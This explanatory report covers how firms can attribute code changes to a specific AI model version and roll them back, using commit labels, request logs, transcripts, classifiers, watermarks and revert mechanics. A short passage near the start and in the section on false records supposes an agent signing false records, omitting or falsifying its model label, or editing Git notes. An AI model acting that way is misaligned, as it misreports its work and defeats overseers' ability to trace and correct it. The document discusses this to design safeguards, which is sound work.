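A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may have been wrong when it was signed. If the agent can use the key, the signature adds little, because the agent could sign a false record.

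### False, missing and incomplete records

In March 2026 Microsoft added an option to its code editor, VS Code, to credit Copilot as co-author of commits that contain AI-generated code. The option was off by default until 16 April, when the VS Code team merged a change that switched it on in its broadest form, without a release note, as It's FOSS reports. Developers using version 1.117 then found Copilot credited in commits they had made without it. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*.

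One of the false labels reached a project of 3GPP, the body that develops standards for mobile networks. 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to replace the message of a single commit. Git computes a commit's hash partly from its message, so correcting the message changes the hash of that commit and of every commit built on it. Any notes attached to those commits then need to be moved. A firm could instead leave the false labels in place and keep a list of them.

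A record can also lack the model version. muraalee (2026), a contributor to Agent Trace, found that Claude Code did not pass the model's name to the program that wrote the records, so its records had no model identifier. muraalee also fixed an error that had credited Claude Code with three lines when it had added one. The program had counted the unchanged lines that Claude Code's edit command includes on either side of a change.

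Some edits leave no record. Git AI recognizes edits by the names of the tools that agents call. When GitHub changed the tool names in Copilot's command-line program, and when Cursor added a new tool, Git AI silently stopped tracking some AI edits until its developers updated it. Some teams also lost attribution under heavy load, and one way of updating a repository could drop the notes.

Git AI's developers have fixed these faults and now test the tool with random sequences of history changes. But a failure of this sort removes the records for one agent from one date onwards, and that could easily be the date the agent switched to a new model.

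Git AI still has gaps, including a few less common Git commands such as `git mv` and `filter-branch`. Merges made on a hosting site need separate handling, presumably because the site creates the new commit on its own servers, while Git AI runs on developers' machines.

People can also make the record less accurate. If a developer copies a function from a chat window into the editor, Git AI will presumably count it as human-written, because no agent called a tool. If an engineer renames one variable in a generated line, the line is attributed to the engineer, even though the model wrote the logic. Agent Trace has a "mixed" category for such cases. Git AI deliberately does not try to guess authorship from the code itself.

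The agent may also write the record. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's version of the patch, said he had easily taught an agent to state in the trailer whether the LLM had helped with design, code or tests. He suggested putting the request in an instruction file. The label then depends on the model following an instruction, which a faulty version may fail to follow. A version that hides what it does could omit the label or name another model.

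Records that the harness creates are safer, though an agent with command-line access can edit Git notes too. For important repositories, the server that accepts merges could reject any agent commit that lacks a session identifier and check the rest against the gateway's log. This would work only if the agent couldn't write to that log. The check would also catch cases where the harness recorded the model it requested but a different model answered.

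### How many changes carry a label

Corbet counted 706 commits with an Assisted-by trailer in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Calculating what share of AI-assisted commits carried the trailer would also require knowing how many commits were AI-assisted, a question Corbet himself raised. The share would be half if people used AI in 10% of all commits, and a fifth if they used it in 25%.

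The count also leaves out labels that somebody removed. Corbet reported that at least one maintainer strips the trailers from patches before applying them. He said disregard for the rule was widespread and argued that the project should either enforce it or drop it.

Coverage should be higher in a firm whose harness adds the labels, because nobody has to remember to add them. Git AI's list of past failures suggests that coverage will still be below 100%.

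### Settings, wiki pages and documents

Agents make many changes that never become commits, such as edits to wiki pages. Most wikis keep earlier versions of each page with an account name, a time and sometimes a comment. If the agent has its own account and puts its session identifier in the comment, the firm can look up the model version in its request logs. This works for the runbook in the invented firm's wiki until someone copies the text into another page, where the history starts again under that person's name.

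Cloud providers keep similar logs of changes to infrastructure. Amazon's CloudTrail records who made a change and when, including changes made through the web console. When a firm issues temporary credentials to an agent, it can use the agent's session identifier as the session name that appears in those entries. The agent and the person supervising it each need to use their own account, or the entries won't show which of them made a change.

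Changes to office documents are harder to trace. Word can mark each insertion with a name and a time, but the marks disappear once someone accepts the changes, and people email copies that have no link to the original. The firm can record which session created a file, but after a month of human editing it will probably not be able to tell which sentences the model wrote.

A firm can more easily adapt a database that it runs itself. The invented firm stores its prompts and tool list in one, so it could add a column for the session identifier and keep old rows instead of overwriting them. Where possible, moving settings and prompts into files in a repository is simpler still, because the tools for commits then cover them too.

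### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that writes ordinary business software would not usually count as high-risk.

Even if a firm uses a coding agent to build a hiring system, Article 12 covers what happens when the hiring system runs, not which model wrote its code. The Act's rules on technical documentation come closer, because they require the provider of a high-risk system to describe how it developed the system, including its use of third-party tools where relevant, but they don't require a record of each change. Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which would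 have been long enough for the Claude Code case.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. It does not mention source code, though the requirement could cover it because language models produce code as text. However, the Act's recitals base the requirement on the risks of misinformation, fraud and impersonation, which source code seldom raises. The article also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

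The answer makes little difference to a rollback. The mark has to show that AI generated the content, but it does not have to name the model version. The duty also falls on the provider of the AI system. A firm that wants to trace changes to a version will therefore have to set up its own records.

### The dispute over labelling

In January 2026, Linux kernel developers discussed guidelines for AI-generated contributions. Lorenzo Stoakes objected to describing language models as just another tool because he thought this ignored the threat of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made patches. Torvalds (2026), who created Linux and leads its development, replied that "the documentation is for good actors" and cannot solve the problem, because people who send in such patches will not label them.

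He objected to kernel documentation that takes a stance on AI, but nothing in that argument rules out labels from honest contributors. In a July message quoted by Willison (2026), he called AI a useful tool like other tools and added that anyone who objected could start their own copy of the project.

Brauner would have preferred to go further and end disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group ignore the rule. The next day Jeff Layton proposed that in a patch quoted by Pinchart (2026), arguing that the data was flawed and that nobody had a clear purpose for it. Carvalho Chehab (2026) said he did not care which tools a developer used as long as the patch met his standards in review. He also thought bad AI patches were usually easy to recognize from their florid descriptions and pointless rewrites.

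Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, opposed Layton's patch. He said he already used the label to decide how to review many patches, and that people who lied about it were to blame for doing so. Stoakes (2026), who quotes this exchange, agreed that some information was better than none, but was happy to drop the model's name.

Most of this debate is about reviewing a new patch. A firm tracing a faulty version is dealing with code that has already passed review, as Anthropic's idle-session bug did. The firm needs to know which of several thousand accepted changes to review again, and judging code on its merits, though good advice, doesn't identify them. Corbet's original reasons for naming the model are stronger for this purpose than the kernel developers' decision suggests.

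The point about dishonest contributors also matters less inside a firm. The kernel's maintainers accept patches from strangers whose machines they do not control, whereas an employer can install the same harness for everyone and have it add the label. The employer cannot stop an employee from pasting in code from a private account, so some work will always stay unlabelled.

The kernel developers' practical objections are fairly easy to solve. Theodore Ts'o, whose message Carvalho Chehab quotes, pointed out that some developers use models whose names are not yet public, and that the harness can matter as much as the model. Kroah-Hartman suggested that contributors could make up a name. If each model version and harness version had a fixed, unbranded code, the history would not advertise any product, and developers could still search it by version.

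### The invented firm with labels

Suppose the invented firm's harness labels every agent change with the exact model version that made it, and 85% of the labels survive. The surviving labels cover 6,800 of the 8,000 agent changes, including 2,040 of the 2,400 made by the faulty version.

The other 1,200 agent changes have no label. The firm's agents normally commit under their own names, but in this example these changes carry engineers' names because engineers squashed the commits or pasted in the code. They look the same as the 2,000 changes that people wrote. The firm therefore has 3,200 unlabelled changes, and 360 of them, about one in nine, came from the faulty version.

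If the firm had used the kernel's current label, all 10,000 changes would still be suspect, including the 6,800 with labels and the 3,200 without.

The figure of 2,040 is based on the assumption that labels go missing equally often for every version. If an update broke the labels for the faulty version in particular, that version could have made all 1,200 unlabelled agent changes, and a search by label would find only half of its 2,400 changes. Investigators could at least detect the gap from the request logs, because many of the faulty version's sessions would have no matching labelled commit.

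## Finding a version's work where no record exists

The invented firm has 3,200 unlabeled changes, and 360 of them came from the faulty version. To find those 360, an investigator has to rely on evidence that other systems happened to keep. Request logs and session files are the best evidence because they record the model version. Patterns in branch names and commit messages usually identify only a product such as Copilot, and a classifier run on the code gives only a probability.

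### Request and billing logs

A firm that kept no log of served versions may be able to get one from its provider. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a dashboard that shows each step of an agent's session, including tool calls and work delegated to other agents. Users can filter sessions by model and date, and export them. If a trace includes the text that the agent wrote to a file, the investigator can search the repository for that text. Finding it there is much stronger evidence than a matching time.

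Some logs contain only times and model names. If an engineer's account sent 40 requests to the faulty version between 14:00 and 14:25, and the engineer committed code at 14:27, the faulty version probably wrote at least some of it. But the times aren't enough to identify the faulty version's code if the engineer was also running a second agent on another model, or pasted the code in two days later.

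Git stores an author date and a committer date for each commit. A rebase normally changes only the committer date, so the investigator should use the author date. A squash merge usually creates a new commit with new dates, though the hosting site may still list the original commits.

Billing records are less detailed, but firms tend to keep them for years. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* describes token counts (a token is a short piece of text) for each turn of an agent and its sub-agents. Even daily totals can rule out the faulty version as the source of some changes. If a team's total for that version on Tuesday is zero, the version wrote none of the team's code that day, unless somebody used a private account.

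The detailed logs may be deleted before anyone needs them to trace a faulty version's work. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days by default, and firms on its Enterprise plan can arrange for it to keep none. A firm that chose this for confidentiality has no logs to request from Anthropic.

### Session files on developers' machines

Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session on the developer's machine. According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, every line has a time, a session identifier, the working directory, the Git branch and the program version. The sample record in Glama's *Claude Code Data Sources* also names the exact model, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and marks messages from sub-agents. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, which documents a program that collects these files, states that they contain the prompts, tool inputs and tool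 results in full.

The investigator can use them to rebuild the missing labels:

1. List the sessions in which the faulty version answered at least once.
2. Extract the file name and the new text from each edit that it made.
3. Search for that text in later commits, starting with the branch named in the transcript.
4. Read the sessions in which the agent changed files through shell commands, since the transcript may show the command without the text it produced.

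Other tools save less. *Accessing the Full Agent Transcript in Cursor*, a post on Cursor's forum, reports that the transcripts contain tool inputs but no outputs. The inputs are usually enough to trace an edit, because they include the new text, but the test results and error messages that the agent was responding to are missing.

Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, the developer tsukuboshi (2026) describes learning this only after looking for a conversation more than a month old. Willison (2025) recommends setting the retention period to 99,999 days, or about 274 years.

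When Anthropic explained the Claude Code faults of 2026, customers who had kept the default setting had two days left to save the transcripts from the start of the idle-session bug.

A firm should therefore stop automatic deletion on every machine as soon as it suspects a fault. If the invented firm does so on day 47, it still has the last 30 days of transcripts. About 230 of the 360 changes fall within those 30 days if the changes were spread evenly over the 47 days.

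### Branch names and commit habits

Some agents put their name in the branches they create. Others write commit messages and pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of commits, in recognizable ways. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that 97% of Copilot's pull requests began with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code typically wrote a summary line followed by bullet points. Its median commit message had 231 characters, compared with 58 for the agent with the next-longest messages and 35 for OpenAI's Codex.

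CHAOSS's *ai-detection-action* is an open-source program that searches commits for this kind of evidence, such as co-author lines and mentions of a tool, and gives each finding a confidence level. Combining several searches is best. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched 180 million repositories using configuration files, commit messages, author names and known bots, and no single method caught more than a fraction of the AI activity. Compared with their commit search, a dataset based on pull requests missed 79% of the projects that used Claude Code, while the commit search missed essentially all the projects that used Codex.

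Classifiers can tell agents apart by the same habits. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained one on 33,580 pull requests from five agents and reported an F1 score of 0.972. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's answers that are right, with recall, the share of each agent's pull requests that it identifies. In *AgenTag*, he removed the agents' names, links and trailers from the same pull requests, and new classifiers still scored 0.96. On a more balanced sample, the classifier scored 0.91 using the text and other features of the pull requests, but only 0.59 using the code alone. Claude Code was the hardest agent to recognize, with a score of 0.72 from the original text and 0.45 without the markers, though he had only 458 of its pull requests.

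Descriptions of these habits also need checking. Ghaleb's earlier paper described Codex's commit messages as unusually detailed, whereas *AgenTag* found them to be the shortest of all. The earlier analysis showed how much message format helped the classifier, but not whether Codex scored high or low on it. An investigator who relied on that paper would have searched for the wrong commits.

These habits probably come more from the harness and its prompts than from the weights. Copilot's pull requests may well still start with "Initial plan" after Copilot changes model versions. An investigator can then use the phrase to narrow the search to Copilot, but still needs a log to find out which version Copilot was using that day.

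### How a classifier judges code

A classifier learns from examples whose author is already known. One approach measures features of each program, such as the number of comments, the depth of nested statements and which kinds of statement follow which. The classifier then learns which combinations are typical of each author. The other approach trains a small language model on the code itself, and the model learns the differences from that.

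Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) used both approaches in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*. They built their best classifier from the part of CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters, that processes code, and added two layers that turn its output into a probability for each candidate author. The classifier uses only the first 512 tokens of a program.

Comments were one of the best clues to which model wrote a program. When asked for a program that prints one line, GPT-4o explained the code in comments and GPT-4.1 did not. Removing all comments lowered the accuracy of another classifier, BERT, from 92.7% to 85.5% on a test with five candidate models.

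### Telling AI code from human code

In SemEval-2026 Task 13, a competition for research teams, classifiers had to tell AI code from human code. The training set had 500,000 samples, mostly in Python, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), while the final test added new programming languages and kinds of software. The classifier in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored an F1 of 0.993 on familiar material and 0.845 on the final test. The one in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) scored 0.789, compared with 0.305 for a standard classifier.

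The competition used complete samples written either by a person or by a model. Real commits are harder to classify. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the firm's problem. The researchers collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, hid the agents' signatures and tested several detectors on repositories the detectors had not seen.

The best detector had an AUC of 0.859. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would give 0.5. Agents wrote 5.9% of the commits in the test. The detector found half of these, but two out of three commits it flagged came from the human group. Some of those may have been unlabelled AI work, in which case the true precision is a little higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, without special training, did about as well as the simpler detectors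 on a smaller sample.

Most of the signal came from long commit messages and large changes. The AUC was 0.716 using only the code, and it fell to 0.533, barely better than guessing, when the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month. This kind of detection would be less useful to the invented firm, because its engineers squashed or pasted in the unlabelled agent changes and may well have written the commit messages themselves.

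Detectors also perform poorly on agents that were missing from their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues trained their best detector without Claude Code, its AUC on Claude Code's commits was 0.524, and it flagged only 2.4% of them. Performance can decline over time even on agents that were in the training data. The AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer of its commits followed an old message template.

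### Telling one model from another

Bisztray and colleagues gave 4,000 programming tasks in C to eight models, which produced 32,000 programs. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) built a similar collection of 50,000 JavaScript programs from 20 models. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared pairs of models from the same family.

| Study | Candidates | Best accuracy | Guessing |
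|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | 5 models from different companies | 95.4% | 20% |
| Bisztray and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 50% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | 5 GPT models | 95.8% | 20% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | 10 models | 94.6% | 10% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | 20 models | 88.5% | 5% |
| *Every Model Leaves a Trace* | Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 50% |

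The high figures don't seem to depend on the classifier having seen the same tasks. When Tihanyi and colleagues tried one of their classifiers on 500 programs for new tasks, its score fell by only one or two percentage points. But every program was complete and came from a single model on a known list, whereas a commit often changes a few lines in a file that several people and agents have already edited.

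Attribution is also less reliable when the mix of authors is uneven, as it is in most repositories. Chauhan and Nur trained a classifier to choose between human authors and ten model families on data that was 88.4% human. It was right 88.4% of the time, the same as if it had labelled everything human, and its average F1 across the classes was 0.086. Giving more weight to the rare classes raised the average F1 to 0.345.

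None of these studies measures how much accuracy falls after ordinary human editing. The nearest tests use automatic changes. When Tihanyi and colleagues shortened the names of variables and functions, accuracy with 20 candidates dropped to 83.6%. Having a model rewrite the code reduces performance more. Bisztray and colleagues cite CodeMirage, a study of AI and human code in ten languages, in which F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after one model paraphrased another's work. The effect of human editing probably falls between the two, depending on how much of the code people replace.

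### Neighbouring versions

The firm needs to tell one version's work from that of the versions just before and after it, and none of these studies tests two successive sets of weights sold under the same product name. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are about a year apart. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 are closer to the firm's case because they are neighbouring releases of the same size, but the methods in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* were right only 60% to 72% of the time on that pair. Tihanyi and colleagues also found that most errors within the GPT family were between close variants, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

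Research may not fill this gap soon. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) gives incident investigation as one reason to identify the exact model, but *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that doing so is becoming impractical as the number of models grows, and sets the easier task of identifying the model family.

The invented firm could train its own classifier. It has 2,040 labelled changes from the faulty version and 4,760 from others, and Bisztray and colleagues found that about 2,000 programs per model would have been enough for their five-way test. The firm could set aside some labelled changes to measure the classifier's error rates on its own code. It should compare changes from the same teams and weeks, or the classifier may learn to recognize the billing project instead of the model.

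Examples of human code are harder to choose. Commits from before the firm had agents can safely be treated as human, but Horikawa and colleagues found that people now write longer messages and change more lines per file than they used to. One of their detectors scored 0.841 when tested against older human commits and 0.792 against current ones, so old examples would make the firm's classifier look better than it is.

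### Watermarks in code

A model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a line of code. Some watermarking schemes use a secret key to favour certain choices, and anyone with the key can later check whether those choices appear more often than they would by chance. Others alter finished code, for example by renaming variables. If a supplier gave each model version its own key, the watermark could identify the version even after an engineer had pasted the code in under their own name.

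A watermark helps only if the supplier switched it on before the faulty version wrote the code. Short changes are also hard to watermark because they leave the model few choices about what to write; a fix that replaces `<` with `<=`, for example, has no room for a mark.

Rewriting code removes much of the watermark signal. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed to survive rewriting and tests it against rewriting by five language models. The average AUC for detection was 0.742, and the detector read 75.3% of the hidden bits correctly. Eight bits can number 256 model versions, but at that accuracy the detector would read all eight correctly only about one time in ten, if errors are independent. Error correction would help, but the extra bits would require more code to hide them in.

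In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), only 32.8% of the marks survived when GPT-3.5 rewrote the files, and the paper attributes their survival to GPT-3.5 leaving some of the code unchanged. Correcting two lines would damage a watermark much less than a complete rewrite would, so a watermark could still be useful for code that the firm has barely changed.

### What the error rates mean for 3,200 changes

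Suppose the invented firm's logs and transcripts have expired and it has only a classifier to identify the faulty version's changes. The faulty version made 360 of the 3,200 unlabelled changes. The classifier finds 90% of these, flagging 324 and missing 36. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 2,840, which is 284 changes. Because the faulty version made so few of the changes, only 53% of those flagged are its work.

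In general, if the faulty version made a share $s$ of the changes, and the classifier has recall $r$ and a false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rs}{rs + f(1-s)}.$$

A small $s$ lowers the precision even if the classifier stays the same. If the faulty version had made all 1,200 of the unlabelled agent changes, the same classifier would have a precision of 84%.

The table applies error rates from the studies to the firm's 3,200 changes. The figures for the two comparisons between models are calculated as if the classifier were equally accurate on both models' changes and treated people's changes like those of the other model.

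| Error rates | Faulty version's changes flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 90% recall, 10% false positives | 324 | 284 | 53% | 36 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, complete C programs | 351 | 69 | 84% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 259 | 795 | 25% | 101 |
| Agents and people, real commits | 179 | 543 | 25% | 181 |

The last row uses results from Horikawa and colleagues, whose best detector found 49.7% of agent commits and wrongly flagged about 6.3% of human ones (calculated from the precision and recall they report). The detector can't tell model versions apart, so it would also flag 417 changes by agents on other versions. It would wrongly flag 125 changes by people as well.

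The GPT result is better than the assumed one, but it comes from whole programs written by two models released a year apart. The last two rows are probably closer to what the firm would get for neighbouring versions in an edited repository. Even those may be optimistic, because a classifier that had to separate agents from people, and then one version from the next, would make errors at both steps.

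The scores can still help the firm decide what to read first. In one test by Horikawa and colleagues, agents had written 32% of the commits in the top-scoring 1%, compared with 5.9% overall. A low score is much less useful for clearing a change. At the error rates in the last row, the detector would leave 2,478 changes unflagged, and about one in 14 of those would come from the faulty version, compared with one in nine of all changes.

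## Removing a code change that later changes build on

A firm that has found one of the faulty version's commits can try to undo it with a single Git command. Whether that works depends on what people and agents have merged since. The firm needs to know what a revert would break before deciding whether to revert.

### What git revert does

`git revert` records a new commit that removes the lines the old commit added and restores the lines it deleted. The old commit stays in the history.

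To revert the suspect commit, Git runs a three-way merge. It compares each file as that commit left it with the current version and the version just before the commit. Where only the current version differs, Git keeps the current text. Where only the older version differs, Git restores the older text. Where both differ from it and from each other, Git marks a conflict that a person has to resolve.

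Write $s_k$ for the state of the code after commit $k$, and $s_n$ for its state today. Reverting commit $k$ gives

$$R = \operatorname{merge}(s_k;\; s_n,\; s_{k-1}),$$

where $s_k$ is the starting point. If the suspect commit is the latest one, then $k = n$ and today's version is the starting point. Nothing can conflict, and the result is exactly $s_{n-1}$.

If the suspect commit is six weeks old, the difference between $s_k$ and $s_n$ contains everything merged since then, or about 8,900 changes at the invented firm's rate of about 213 a day. If each change has a probability $p$ of editing the same lines as the suspect commit, the chance that none of $m$ later changes edits those lines is $(1-p)^m$. Suppose $p$ is one in 10,000. The chance of a clean revert is then 98% after a day and 41% after six weeks. Real edits cluster in busy files, so the average chance of a clean revert is higher,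 but the chance for a commit in one of those files is much lower.

Git looks only at the places where the suspect commit made its changes. If an engineer has copied the suspect function into another file, the revert removes the original and leaves the copy.

A firm with several commits to revert should start with the newest, so that each commit is undone before the ones it builds on. The `--no-commit` option lets an engineer apply a series of reverts and record them as one commit.

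An engineer can also undo an agent's entire branch by reverting the merge commit that brought it in. According to the Git manual, later merges will then bring in only commits that were not part of the reverted merge. If the agent corrects its branch and the team merges it again, the team gets the corrections without the original code. To get both, the team has to revert the revert before merging again.

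### When one patch can come out alone

Darcs and Pijul are version-control systems that treat a project's history as a collection of patches, or recorded changes. Their underlying theory defines exactly when one patch can be removed while the rest stay in place.

Write $PQ$ for applying patch $P$ and then patch $Q$. The two commute if somebody could have made the same two changes in the opposite order and ended up with the same files:

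$$PQ = Q'P'.$$

$Q'$ and $P'$ make the same changes as $Q$ and $P$, adjusted for their new positions. If $P$ adds three lines at the top of a file and $Q$ edits line 40, then $Q'$ edits line 37. If $P$ and $Q$ edit the same line, they don't commute, because $Q$ replaces text that would not exist without $P$.

Every patch also has an inverse, $P^{-1}$, and applying $P$ and then $P^{-1}$ changes nothing. To remove $P_k$ from a history that ends with $P_n$, swap it with the next patch, then with the one after that, until it is last:

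$$P_kP_{k+1}\cdots P_n = P'_{k+1}\cdots P'_nP'_k.$$

Applying the inverse of $P'_k$ then leaves $P'_{k+1}\cdots P'_n$, all the later work without the suspect patch. $P_k$ can be removed alone only if it commutes with every later patch, so that every swap succeeds. If the swap with $P_j$ fails, $P_j$ depends on $P_k$, and the developer has to either remove $P_j$ and everything that depends on $P_j$ or edit the code by hand.

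Darcs finds dependencies between patches from their text. It also lets developers declare dependencies that the text doesn't show, and Git has no standard way to do this. Pijul gives each line a permanent identity, so it has no line numbers to adjust. Its design draws on *A Categorical Theory of Patches* (2013), which models files as the objects of a mathematical category and patches as the arrows between them.

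Git merges only three states of the files and ignores the steps between them. *Current Concepts in Version Control Systems* (2014) describes Darcs's ability to use changes that a three-way merge leaves out as a possible advantage, but cites no rigorous comparison. Ignoring those steps can help when removing a patch. If a colleague edits a suspect line and later restores it, Git reverts the suspect commit cleanly because the line is just as that commit left it, whereas Darcs would normally treat both edits as dependent on the suspect patch.

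### Five commits, the second one suspect

Suppose the invented firm's billing code has the following five commits. The faulty model version made the second, which changed invoice totals from euros to whole cents.

```
1  billing.py   def invoice_total(items):
                    return sum(i.price for i in items)

2  billing.py   def invoice_total(items):
                    return sum(to_cents(i.price) for i in items)

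                def to_cents(x):
                    return round(x * 100)

3  billing.py       return sum(to_cents(i.price) for i in items
                               if not i.free)

4  refunds.py   from billing import to_cents

5  export.py    euros = invoice_total(items) / 100
```

An engineer now reverts commit 2. Commit 3, which leaves free samples out of the total, edited the same line, so Git reports a conflict. The engineer can resolve it in a minute by restoring `i.price` and keeping the rule about free samples.

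Commit 4 changes a different file, so it commutes with commit 2 and Git reports no conflict. But the revert has removed `to_cents`, so the refunds program fails when it tries to import the function. Any build that loads every file will catch this error.

Commit 5 also commutes with commit 2, and this time the program still runs after the revert. For a purchase of €19.99, `invoice_total` used to return 1999, in cents, and now returns 19.99, in euros. The export still divides by 100, so it reports 20 cents to the accounts department. The tests pass anyway. The export's test replaces `invoice_total` with a stand-in that always returns 1999, and the revert restored the old test of `invoice_total`, which checks for an amount in euros.

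The engineer could avoid all three problems by removing commits 3, 4 and 5 too, but the firm would then lose the rule on free samples, the refunds and the export. In a longer history, removing everything that depends on a suspect commit can discard far more work than the commit itself contains.

### Computing dependence from what the code does

Line-based tools miss the last two dependencies because they compare text. A compiler or type checker finds the missing function. A tool that lists each function's callers would flag commit 5, because that commit calls a function that commit 2 changed. But it would flag every other caller too, including any that work equally well with euros.

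Semantic history slicing narrows this down with tests. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *Semantic Slicing of Software Version Histories*, designed it for a related job, moving a feature from one branch to another without unrelated changes. The developer picks tests that exercise the feature, and the method looks for the commits those tests need:

1. Run the tests on the current code and record which functions they execute.
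2. Add whatever those functions need in order to compile.
3. Go back through the history and keep each commit that changed an executed function or supplied something needed for compiling.
4. Add any commits without which the kept ones would not apply cleanly as text.

To use this for removal, the firm would choose tests for the features it wants to keep. If the resulting slice leaves out the suspect commit, the firm can drop that commit and those tests should still pass. If the slice includes the commit, the features may depend on it.

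The slices tend to include commits that the test doesn't need. In the billing example, the slice for an export test that runs the real `invoice_total` would include commit 3, even if the test data contained no free samples, because commit 3 changed a function that the test executes. *Precise Semantic History Slicing Through Dynamic Delta Refinement*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, makes the slices much smaller by splitting the history into parts, leaving some out and running the tests again. To decide what to try first, the method compares facts that held while the program ran, such as a variable never being negative. Each attempt requires another build and test run, and 8,900 later changes would require many attempts.

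Semantic slicing also depends on good tests. With the stand-in in place, the export's test never executes the real `invoice_total`, so the slice would leave out commit 2 and the firm would conclude that it could remove that commit, the same error that the ordinary test run missed. The available tools are also limited in scope. *CSlicerCloud* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) offered the method as a web service for Java projects on GitHub, and evaluated it on histories from ten open-source projects in which developers had marked the relevant changes.

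If a revert breaks something, related tools can compare the working and failing versions of the program and pick out the statements that could explain the difference. *CoReX* reports, based on a survey of more than 50 practitioners in eight countries, that existing tools of this kind leave out context developers need to understand the failure.

The engineer could check the export much more simply by running it on last month's invoices before and after the revert and comparing the two files. Every amount in the second file would be a hundred times too small, so the error would be hard to miss. This check works for any program that the firm can run on old data without side effects, which excludes one that sends payments. Finding dependence between running systems requires other methods.

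### How soon later changes arrive

The best measurements come from open-source projects. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared how often merged work needed fixing in 2,012 pull requests by agents and 4,063 by people. A language model checked whether each apparent fix corrected the earlier change, and in a hand-checked sample, 90% of the fixes it confirmed were genuine. The table adds revert rates from the census by Khosravani and Mockus. By October 2025, the census had found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, as well as 195,029 by Aider and 20,863 by OpenHands, which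 are also coding tools.

| Measure | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Blocks of added lines changed by the end of 2025 | 39.5% | 44.8% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Files changed again by the end of 2025 | 84.2% | 88.2% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Lines changed or deleted by the end of May 2026 | 24.2% | 34.4% | Xia and Miller |
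| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
| Pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Commits reverted, Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Commits reverted, OpenHands | 1.4% | 1.0% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Commits reverted, Aider | 0.2% | 0.9% | Khosravani and Mockus |

A revert will usually conflict if somebody has edited or deleted any of the affected lines since the merge. The exception is when somebody has deleted the whole block that the commit added, because the revert would have done the same. In the data from *Will It Survive?*, roughly one line in ten changed within two weeks of the merge. Half of the lines that changed at all did so within 40 days, which implies that about 15% of all lines had changed by then, close to the age of the six-week-old commit.

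Whole pull requests become hard to remove sooner than that figure suggests, because a single edited line is enough to stop a revert from going through cleanly and the pull requests contained about 22 separate blocks of added lines on average. A few very large pull requests raise that average. The files changed soonest, with a median of 10 days among those that changed. Much of that editing happens near the suspect lines without touching them. Some of it will be new code that calls or relies on the old code, as in commits 4 and 5, and Git will not report that dependence.

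Whether agents' code is modified sooner than people's is still disputed. In Xia and Miller's raw figures, agents' code seems to last longer, but the agents' lines were younger on average and had less time to change. Comparing code within the same repository, they estimated that agents' lines changed at 1.11 times the rate of human lines, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so there may be no difference.

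Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then analysed their own data in 88 ways. In nearly all of them, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. Of 22 analyses comparing code across repositories, 15 found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. This dispute matters less to a firm that wants to remove code than to researchers, because nothing here suggests that commits by agents become hard to remove much faster or slower than commits by people. Projects differ far more, so a firm would do better to measure its own repository.

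### Fixes, defects and reverts

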